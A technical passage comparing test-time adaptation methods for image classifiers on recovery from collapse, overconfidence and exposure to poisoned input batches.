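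After a collapse, SICL is the only one of these methods designed to reduce confidence in the model's existing predictions. A fixed temperature removes almost none of the overconfidence. EATA-C and MIRA are designed to prevent a collapse, but they probably couldn't reverse one. Both treat a prediction as reliable if it doesn't change when the network is disturbed, and a collapsed network gives the same answer even with some layers skipped or noise added to its last layer. EATA-C would respond to that agreement by making the model even more confident.

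BACS penalizes large changes to the weights, but its accuracy on ImageNet-C still fell close to zero under the most severe change in contrast. Averaging helps after such a failure only if the ten networks fail in different ways. Drift-TTA avoids the problem because it resets its few adjustable parameters after every batch.

Few of these tests would have revealed a slow collapse. Even the EATA-C sequence of 15 corruptions is only a tenth as long as a run of the CCC benchmark.

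None of these studies appears to have tested its repair against poisoned inputs, and some of the repairs give an attacker new ways to interfere. SICL bases the amount of style noise on the spread of the channel means across the batch. A few images with extreme contrast could increase that spread, so that the predicted labels for other people's images would stay the same under fewer style changes. This would lower confidence and give operators more cases to check. MIRA also chooses its noise level from the whole batch. With EATA-C, an attacker could supply images that the model mislabels confidently and consistently, since these would pass its filter and count as reliable. Fixed adapters on a Vision Transformer are safer in this respect, because the model processes each image separately and carries nothing over to the next.
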